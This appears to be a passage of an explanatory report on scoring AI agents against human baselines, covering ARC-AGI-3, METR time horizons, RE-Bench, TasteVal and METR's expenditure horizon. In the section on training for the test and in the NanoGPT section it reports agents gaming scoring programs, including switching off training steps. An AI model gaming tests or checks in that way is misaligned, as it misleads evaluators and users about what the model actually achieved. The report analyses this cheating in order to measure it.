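Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted actions. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit instead of half. In official runs, the foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

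The formula printed in the technical paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 132%. But the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%, and *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, applies the cap after squaring. Under that rule, an agent earns the maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

The score for an environment is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. If an agent scores 115%, 115%, 64% and 25% on the first four levels of a five-level game and fails the last, its weighted total is 1.15 + 2.30 + 1.92 + 1.00 = 6.37. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 42.5%, although the agent completed 80% of the levels. A second cap limits the environment score to the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average over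 all environments.

ARC Prize adopted the current baseline and the 115% cap in April 2026. Previously, the baseline was the second-best person's result, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize explains that on at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a very efficient baseline partly measured luck. Under the old cap, a player who did slightly worse than the baseline on one level also could not reach 100% overall, however well they did on the others.

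Under the new rule, an agent can score 100% even if it falls short of the human baseline on a level, although ARC Prize describes that score as matching or beating the baseline on every level. In a five-level game, an agent with maximum credit on the first four levels can use up to about 19% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%.

### What people would score

The average person would score well below 100% on this scale. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public environments, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played the environment r11l finished it, compared with 2 of the 14 who played bp35. If people are scored like agents, each level they leave unfinished counts as zero. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on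 the public set. The estimate comes from a company whose models take the test, but it is consistent with the completion rate.

On hard levels, the baseline can depend on very few people. Only two people completed the last of bp35's nine levels, so the slower one's result is the baseline. That level makes up a fifth of the environment's score.

Forum user momom2 argues that the foundation designed the metric to guarantee high human scores, punish anything below human level and hide anything above it. The criticism about hiding superhuman results is fair, because an agent reaches the cap so soon. OpenAI's estimate that the average tester scores 48% counts against the claim about high human scores, at least for individuals. But momom2 is right that readers can learn little from a 100% baseline about how people do on average. An agent that scores 48% may look half as good as a human even though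 it has matched the average tester.

### Results in 2026

When the foundation released the benchmark in March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.50% under the April scoring rule. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's next model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists models up to 20 November 2026, includes the later scores below. The two September figures come from ARC Prize's separate analysis of GPT-6 Astra.

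| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The list does not name the harness used for each result. Its GPT-6 score is 99.95%, which matches the run with the provider's harness, so the November scores should not be compared with the 62.7%. Smaller models can still do very badly. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

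Some of the improvement may come from practice with this type of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. ARC Prize credited the model's lead to better logical reasoning. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and scored below it on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. The human testers had seen at most a few other environments in the same session.

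### A person against a model and its harness

GPT-6 Astra's two September scores come from the same environments but different harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also keeps the model's reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

The choice of harness made more difference than how much the model reasoned. With the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across six reasoning settings. With the provider's harness, it ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with reasoning switched off in the provider's harness than with full reasoning in the standard one. It also acknowledges that its earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the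 standard harness.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see a record of recent moves, with short notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, closer to its estimate of 48% for the average tester.

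ARC Prize maintains that people and models received the same information about the games. But a person who works out a rule on one move normally remembers it on the next, while a language model depends on its harness to do so. In terms of memory, the provider's harness therefore gives a fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies, so ARC Prize now reports both results.

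François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings available to every customer if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a harness called Tycho that reached 100% on the public games in July, before Astra's release. Its developers could study those games in advance, so the result is not comparable with a person's first attempt.

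Other harnesses give a model abilities that the human testers did not have. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs. For the maze-like game tu93, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements. The testers could not run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A fair human baseline for this harness would need people who can program and have a computer to use while they play.

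Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the median person in a run with the provider's harness that scored 98.6%. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

### Other game suites with human scores

*AI GameStore* (2026) tests AI models on 100 games adapted from the top charts of Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. Language models adapted the games with some human help. The paper compared people with leading models that can interpret images, giving both the same playing budget, and found large gaps in the models' abilities.

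The human reference comes from 106 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. *VISTA* describes dividing the agent's points by the human median and multiplying by 100, without subtracting the random score. If random play earns 100 points, the median person 1,100 and the agent 2,100, the agent scores 191 and random play scores 9. Subtracting the random score from both the agent's points and the human median would give 200 and 0. The difference is minor here, but in a game where random play earns half the human median, an agent that had learned nothing would score 50.

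Some scores resemble human-relative ones but lack a calibrated human baseline. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tests agents on AGI Maze, which has 106 targets, each with a step limit. It uses ARC-AGI-3's squared formula but replaces the human baseline with 70% of the step limit. The researchers chose that figure after looking at playthroughs by the AGI Maze team, and they call it a pragmatic threshold, not a calibrated human baseline. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that used all 100 would score 49%. Had the threshold been 50% of the limit, the same run would score 25%.

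## Turning human solve times into a time horizon for agents

METR uses human solve times to calculate an agent's time horizon, the length of task that the agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues proposed the measure partly because models now reach top scores on individual tests so quickly that no single test can compare an old model with a new one. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a 50% horizon of two seconds, compared with about 110 minutes for o3.

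### From repeated runs to a curve

The calculation starts with one human time for each task, normally the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. METR then puts the model in a harness and tries it on a small set of development tasks, where staff can fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. In the actual test, METR now runs the model six independent times on each task, down from eight in the original study, and counts each run as a success or a failure.

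The next step is logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome changes with some quantity. Here the outcome is success and the quantity is the logarithm of the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here, p is the agent's predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The regression finds the values of h and β that best fit the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Because the formula uses a logarithm, each doubling of t changes the exponent by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

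Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs on a 30-minute task and in two of eight on an eight-hour task. Eight hours is four doublings of 30 minutes, and the curve crosses 50% halfway, after two doublings. The agent's horizon is therefore two hours, and β is about 0.55. With more than a hundred tasks, no curve of this kind can match every result, so the regression finds the one that fits best overall.

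METR also gives less weight to tasks that are similar to many others in the suite. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks therefore counts three times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of nine times.

### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two horizons determine the curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so β(log2 289 − log2 27) must equal ln 4, or 1.386. Because 289 minutes is 3.42 doublings of 27 minutes, β is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41.

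| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

Each doubling of the time a task takes humans cuts the model's odds of success by a third. Its success rate therefore declines gradually, with no sudden drop past its time horizon. The model should still complete 43% of eight-hour tasks, and it should fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks.

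METR takes the 80% horizon from the same curve as the 50% horizon. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on eight-hour tasks help determine an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. This makes the 80% figure sensitive to the choice of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that reproduces METR's data file from October 2026, gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes on the enlarged suite. The 50% horizon hardly changed, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. The new curve is steeper, but it predicts a success rate of about 41% on an eight-hour task, close to the old curve's prediction.

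Extending the original curve to 99% would give a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the answer considerably.

### Common misreadings

An agent's time horizon is measured by how long a person would need for a task, though people often take it to be the length of time the agent can work unaided. Metavert, for example, describes the leading models of early 2024 as sustaining autonomous work for roughly four minutes, but those four minutes are the time a person would need. According to METR, an agent typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person, partly because it takes fewer actions. It can often write a program in one go and has less to look up. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore work for much less than two hours on a task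 that takes a person two hours.

The human time must also be spent on one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

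An agent with a two-hour horizon may reliably solve some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a second try would raise the share of tasks solved from 50% to about 58%, compared with 75% if it had an even chance on every task.

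The pattern is common in METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures if runs were independent and the curve gave the right chance of success for every task. The actual share is 83%. Ten more runs on the same task therefore add much less information than one run on each of ten new tasks.

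The curve also doesn't directly show when agents go wrong during a task. If an agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes had a constant risk of a fatal mistake for each minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, and it would complete 32% of eight-hour tasks. Opus 4.5's actual curve is much flatter, with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 43% success rate on eight-hour tasks. This may be because an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next, or because the risk is constant within each task but much higher on some tasks than on others. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, concludes that the time-horizon curve cannot identify how the risk changes during a task, but that repeated runs on the same tasks can.

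### METR's results up to November 2026

METR has published two sets of horizons. Time Horizon 1.0 uses 170 tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1, from January 2026, uses 228. When a model's value differs between the two, METR attributes the difference mainly to the changed tasks and to random variation between runs. A value from one set should not be compared with a value from the other. The two sets also don't independently confirm each other, because they share 155 tasks, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

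The table gives the later values for recent models, as listed by Metavert, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
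| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

METR first reported a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. It lowered this to 12.0 hours in March 2026 after finding a mistake in its regularization, which pulls the fitted numbers away from extreme values.

Opus 4.6 has a much longer time horizon than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% success but a shorter one at 80%. On these figures, the two curves cross at tasks of a little over two hours, with Gemini better on shorter tasks and Opus on longer ones. The difference may be noise. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried giving every model the same β, which makes the ranking the same at every success rate. Nguyen and Fithian confirm that this version predicts results on unseen tasks better than METR's standard method on nearly all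 their measures.

The intervals are widest for the best models. METR needs tasks that a model mostly fails to find where its success rate falls to 50%. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours, such as the 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview, are unreliable.

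METR's main finding is the growth rate of the horizon, which it estimates by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of leading models' horizons against their release dates. The estimated rate depends on the period and the tasks.

| Tasks and models | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Original suite, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) |
| Original suite, 2024 models | 143 days |
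| SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | About 70 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models after 2023 | About 129 days (104–158) |

The first three rows come from Kwa and colleagues and the last from Metavert. The 2024 models were already improving faster on the original suite, so the new tasks alone do not explain the faster recent growth. On that suite, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at about the same rate, every 204 days.

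METR then added tasks beyond the old limit. The new tasks should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. In the update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the capabilities involved in AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

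Those human times are estimates, as were most of the times for long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. The exponential trend may well continue into the new range, but the time horizons measured there depend increasingly on how well METR can estimate how long people take on tasks that few have done under test conditions.

### Does twice the human time mean twice the step in difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve that never falls as tasks get longer and is the same for all the models.

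The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Between those lengths, a task that takes people ten times as long is only slightly harder for agents. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

A more elaborate version of their method gives each task its own difficulty, estimated partly from which agents solve it. Two tasks with the same human time can then differ in difficulty, and similar tasks can all be unusually hard or easy. To test both versions, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to four-fifths of the task families, predicted the results on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had covered every family. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the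 gain came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the strongest models, the three methods gave nearly the same curve.

The flat region may partly reflect how METR timed people. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading instructions and submitting answers took up much of the recorded time, so a difference in recorded time between two such tasks may have little to do with their difficulty. The flat region extends to 30 minutes, however, so this could explain all of it only if similar delays affected the longer tasks too.

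Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own curve do. So METR's chart is a good record of how ability on these tasks has grown, even where the number of minutes it gives for a model is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in METR's data.

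Their result matters more for the future of the measure. The existing tasks run up to about 30 hours, and there is no reason the nearly straight relationship must continue beyond that. If difficulty barely rises between, say, one-week and one-month tasks, a slightly better model could quadruple its horizon. If it rises steeply, models could improve considerably with little change in their horizons. To check this, researchers need reliable human times for the longer tasks.

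### Why the trend is more certain than the levels

An error that changes all human times by the same factor changes every horizon but not the rate of growth. If the leading horizon rises from 15 minutes to 16 hours in two years, it doubles six times, or once every four months. The table shows how these figures would change if METR has misjudged the human times.

| Error in the human times | Correct horizons | Correct doubling time |
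|---|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes to 16 hours | 4 months |
| All tasks really take twice as long | 30 minutes to 32 hours | 4 months |
| The 16-hour tasks really take 64 hours | 15 minutes to 64 hours | 3 months |
| The 16-hour tasks really take 4 hours | 15 minutes to 4 hours | 6 months |

An error changes the trend only if it grows or shrinks with task length. Chance in the selection of tasks has a similar effect to a uniform error, because if METR happens to choose tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon rises. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon.

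*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in the human times affect the results. METR treats each human time as exact, although it may come from a few people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included. The work is an unreviewed forum post, and AI wrote nearly all of the code, but it accounts for a source of error that METR's own intervals leave out.

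Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The levels changed much more:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between individual people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

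If Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, the true value could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. An error like this could occur if METR's recruits were all unusually fast or unusually slow.

Accounting for failed human attempts would change the trend little, even though people fail more often on long tasks. Suppose the correction raised GPT-4's 4-minute horizon by 28% and Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 47%. The gap between them would grow from 7.5 to 7.7 doublings, and the doubling time would shorten by less than 3%.

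ErnestScribbler could not test one possible error that might have a larger effect, and has asked METR for the data. METR may have had stronger baseliners on its harder tasks, because staff matched people to tasks by hand and only successful attempts count. If so, a task recorded as eight hours might take the people who did the easy tasks 20 hours. Measured against the same people throughout, the latest models would have longer horizons, and the true trend would be steeper than METR's. METR also relies on estimates for some solve times, and if it overestimates those for the longest tasks, its trend is instead too steep.

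The trend on SWE-bench Verified may already be distorted, because Kwa and colleagues suggest that its estimated human times are too short, particularly for the easier problems. In METR's small check, problems labelled as under 15 minutes took people a geometric mean of about 33 minutes, while those labelled as one to four hours took two to three hours. If we take the labels to mean 7.5 minutes and two hours, they differ by a factor of 16, while the measured times differ by a factor of about 4.5. That distortion alone would make a doubling time of 143 days appear to be about 78 days, close to the 70 that Kwa and colleagues found. This calculation uses only six attempts, so the match may be partly luck.

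How researchers use the human results can also change the trend. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares agents with the success rate of METR's baseliners instead of a fixed 50% success rate. An agent's horizon is then the length of the longest task on which it is more reliable than people, which is where the human and AI success curves cross. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the usual 50% horizon over the same period.

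Much of the difference may arise because people also succeed less often as tasks get longer, so both curves slope downwards. If the slopes are similar, a small improvement in the agent moves the crossing point a long way. For example, if human success falls 72% as steeply as the agent's on a log-odds scale, the crossing point moves 1 / (1 − 0.72), or about 3.6, times as fast as the 50% horizon. This is roughly the ratio of 6.8 to 1.9. METR's pay scheme encouraged people to give up on long tasks, which probably made the human curve steeper. Baseliners with good reason to persist might have produced a much slower trend on this measure.

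Even perfect human times would not show how the trend will continue. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 forum post by Jonas Moss, fits four statistical models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The models fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that the horizon would pass one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Using the faster rate of recent years, Metavert puts the date at mid-2027.

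### Training for the test and cheating

A model's horizon can also rise without a matching improvement in ability. In 2025, the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, a range that contained only 14 of METR's tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, even by accident. A commenter replied that the exponential trend also rests on six years of earlier results and on other sets of tasks. Those results are good evidence for the long-run trend, but they give little reason to trust the exact horizon measured for a new model.

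Cheating has a larger measured effect. Agents sometimes get the scoring program to record a success without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the program. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers decide how to rescore the flagged runs. The rescoring decision determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert gives the three figures from METR's June 2026 report.

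| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | The model would have failed if it had worked honestly |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | The honest runs are typical of the rest |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Cheating is as good as doing the task |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals more than a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of 129 days. The two higher figures are also far longer than the longest tasks in the suite, so they depend on extrapolating the curve beyond the data.

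METR discarded human attempts in which baseliners used banned AI tools, and discarding the model's cheating runs in the same way gives a time horizon of 71 hours. But another baseliner can still supply an honest time for a task after one person's attempt is discarded, whereas discarding a model's runs removes evidence about the model itself. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs will be mostly on tasks it can do, and the horizon will be too long. The 11.3-hour figure is more cautious, but it is too low if the model could have honestly completed some of the tasks on which it cheated.

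The problem extends beyond one model. In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. These long tasks largely determine the horizons of the newest models but have little effect on those of older ones. If reviewers miss some of the cheating, the latest horizons will be too high and the trend will look steeper than it is.

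## How the gap changes with budget and with the kind of work

A time horizon summarises an agent's results as a single task length. It leaves out how much time or money the agent and the person could each spend, and a different budget can change which of them is ahead. The gap between them also varies across kinds of work that take people equally long.

### RE-Bench

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin et al., 2024) compared AI agents with 61 machine-learning experts on seven research problems. One problem was to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Another was to fine-tune GPT-2, an older language model, to answer questions. The experts and the agents started from the same solution, and both had a way to score their progress and a machine with one to six H100s (Nvidia processors used for training AI models).

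The benchmark's normalized score is 0 for the starting solution and 1 for a strong reference solution prepared by the designers, and scores above 1 are possible. A score of 1 is therefore higher than the average expert's. The experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, of which 82% scored above 0 and 24% matched or beat the reference.

| Total time per problem | Experts and best agents compared |
|---|---|
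| 2 hours | The agents score four times as high |
| 8 hours | The experts are narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts score twice as high |

The agents, built on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these were barely better than the starting point, but a few were excellent. On the kernel problem, both models found better solutions than any of the nine experts who tried it. The experts started slowly and kept improving. Every human attempt lasted eight hours, so the two-hour human score presumably measures unfinished work by people who expected six more hours, and they might have done better with a two-hour deadline.

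### Matching short runs to human hours

Agents often get stuck, so one long run may be a poor use of the time budget. Wijk and colleagues therefore split each agent's budget into several independent runs and kept the best result, a method called best-of-k, where k is the number of runs. An eight-hour budget allows one run of eight hours, four of two hours or sixteen of 30 minutes.

Suppose an agent scores 1 in a tenth of its 30-minute runs and 0 in the rest, so its average score is 0.1. With four runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so its expected best score is 0.34. With sixteen runs, which take eight hours in total, its expected best score is 0.81. That is about eight times its expected score from a single run, even though the agent carries nothing over from one run to the next.

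This method is fair only if someone can tell which run is best. The RE-Bench agents could tell because they had the scoring program. Without such a program, a person would have to read all sixteen solutions, and that time should count toward the budget.

The human result in the 32-hour comparison is also a best-of-k score, taken from four experts who worked separately for eight hours each. One expert with 32 hours could build on their own earlier work, so the comparison may understate what a person can do with a longer budget.

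A comparison that allows only short runs can also understate the ability of newer agents that make good use of long ones. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems in AI infrastructure, compared one long run with two or four shorter runs that used the same total processor time. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each attempted six tasks. The long run did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all four on whole systems. The three exceptions were all Opus 5.5's. On operators, which are small, self-contained pieces of code, four short runs did about as well as one long one.

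### Newer models against experts

Both agents tested in RE-Bench are now old. In a note on the costs of AI research, METR (2026) observes that reports on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, reduce benchmarks of this type to a threshold based on human time. That threshold does not show where the human and agent curves cross.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a more recent comparison with full curves. It is designed to measure how well a researcher chooses experiments and interprets the results, separately from programming skill. On each of eight problems, the person or model being tested describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back without being told whether it is working for a human or a model. The budget is 40 hours of computing on one H100, within 120 hours of elapsed time.

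Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The human baseline is the best expert attempt on each problem, which is a demanding standard because the models' figures are averages over six runs.

Opus 5.5 beat this baseline with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15–4.37). The multiplier compares how much computing each side needs to reach the same score. If the expert ends at some score after 40 hours and the model gets there in 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn also compare final scores, and the two measures give very different rates of progress:

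- The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025.
- Their final score relative to the expert has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

Both trends come from the same runs, but they can differ because progress on a problem usually slows, so the last few points of score use up much of the budget. A model that ends 10% above the expert may have passed the expert's score halfway through, which gives it a multiplier of 2 for a small advantage. The multiplier is therefore the relevant measure for a laboratory short of computing time, while one that wants the best possible result learns more from the final score.

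Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what people would cost. Giving agents and experts equal hours therefore means spending far more on the experts. For the same money, an agent could run for longer or make many more attempts, though the benefit depends on whether it is still improving.

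### The expenditure horizon

In its note, METR proposes comparing people and agents by total cost, including wages, model use and computing for experiments. An agent's expenditure horizon is the amount of spending at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

Suppose people can speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500, while an agent finds its best ideas early and then runs out.

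| Spending | Agent's speed-up | Human speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| $1,000 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| $10,000 | 1.4% | 4.0% |

The expenditure horizon is $3,000, but a sensible manager would switch to people sooner. The first $1,000 spent on the agent buys a 1% speed-up that would cost $2,500 in human work, a saving of $1,500. The next $2,000 buys another 0.2%, which people could provide for $500. METR calls the $1,500 the cost saving and considers it closer to the agent's economic value than the horizon is, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

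Running the agent again would not necessarily double its gain. METR compares the problem to picking apples. If an agent can reach only the lower branches, a second agent of the same kind will find most of them already bare. A person can reach higher and pick the apples the agent had to leave.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. In an earlier note, METR (2026) explained that a contest with many contributors is useful because its history can be used to roughly estimate how much human effort went into it.

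METR started its agents from record 78, set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. It made six long runs with budgets of up to about $10,000 each. When METR retested the final programs, it found that the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speed-up of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with roughly $250,000 of human effort on the contest.

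Even those gains may be overstated. The contest's maintainer thought only about 70% of the better models' changes were fit to include, and described most of them as adjustments to settings. Some agents also tried to cheat, such as by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

The human cost of $2,500 per 1% is the weakest figure in the calculation. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1%, and priced that work at $150 an hour. A language model that estimated the effort behind each contribution gave a similar number, but METR calls these estimates very speculative. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and people are likely to misremember that kind of time. The $2,500 also covers only labour, whereas experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs.

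An error in the estimated human cost per 1% directly changes the horizon. If people need $5,000 per 1%, a horizon of $3,300 becomes at least $6,600, because the agent can only improve further as it spends more. If they need $1,250, it falls to $1,650 or less. METR argues that such errors should not change the ranking of models, which is likely if the models' curves have similar shapes. The dollar amounts are accurate to within a factor of two at best.

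METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8. It expects the measure to stop working when agents no longer fall behind people at large budgets, because the curves will then never cross. The TasteVal results suggest this may already be happening on some short research problems, where an agent can beat the best expert's final result at a small fraction of the cost.

### Passing tests and being fit to use

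Training time is a clear measure of success on NanoGPT. Much other work has requirements that a program cannot easily check, so an agent may do well on the measured part and leave the rest unfinished.

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared the two standards on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. METR gave the issues to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose code passed the maintainers' own tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found that none was ready to merge.

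Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar faults. One still had part of the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of these four usable, about a third of the time the original work took.

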